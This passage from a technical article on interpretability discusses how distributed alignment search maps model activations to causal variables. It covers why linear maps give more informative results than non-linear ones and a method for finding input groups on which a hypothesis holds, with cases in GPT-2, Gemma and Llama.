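The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the repeated-name sentences with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the dimensions in the middle layer. Their non-linear map, an invertible neural network, reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of all sizes. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint.

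With a linear map, by contrast, IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy over training and came close to perfect only at the end. A rotation cannot do much computation, so the model's own layers have to do any non-linear step from the variable to the answer. Restricting the map in this way is what makes a DAS result informative. The result means that the variable is available to the rest of the model in a simple form, which would be true of almost everything if the map could be arbitrarily complex.

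The restriction is an assumption, and DAS cannot confirm it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding on this evidence but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests a rotation can also learn part of a task. This is consistent with DAS becoming less selective in the larger Pythia models.

Testing on new inputs is a second safeguard. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but was still perfect on the trained one, where the linear map also scored reasonably well. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a search can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

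### Inputs on which a hypothesis holds

An IIA is an average, so a score of 0.78 could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right everywhere or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May 2026, offers a way to tell:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, and find a candidate location for the variable.
2. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer.
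3. Search for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

The researchers first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". They deliberately searched for the final answer at a token where the model had not finished computing it, and got an IIA of about 0.78. In the group of inputs where the swaps worked, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was C. The subspace held C, which matches the answer only on those inputs. When the researchers repeated the procedure on "A and B", they found A as a separate variable.

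They also applied it to binding in Gemma-2-2B, using lists of ten groups to test the hypothesis that the model finds an item by its place in the list. Only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. The good group consisted mostly of questions about the first three places and the last one, which matches what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found by testing each place separately. A classifier that used only the place selected new inputs with an IIA of 90 per cent, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder selected inputs with an IIA of 98 per cent.

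The third case is the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. The MDAS subspace had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent on new examples, and about 10 per cent of pairs were linked. The good groups were English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. The paper concludes that the subspace preserves a few coarse clusters rather than language in general.

Even that may be generous, because two English-speaking cities have the same language. The hypothesis predicts no change when we swap between them, so a swap that did nothing would pass the test. A good group supports a hypothesis only if the variable takes different values within it, as the place in the list did in Gemma.
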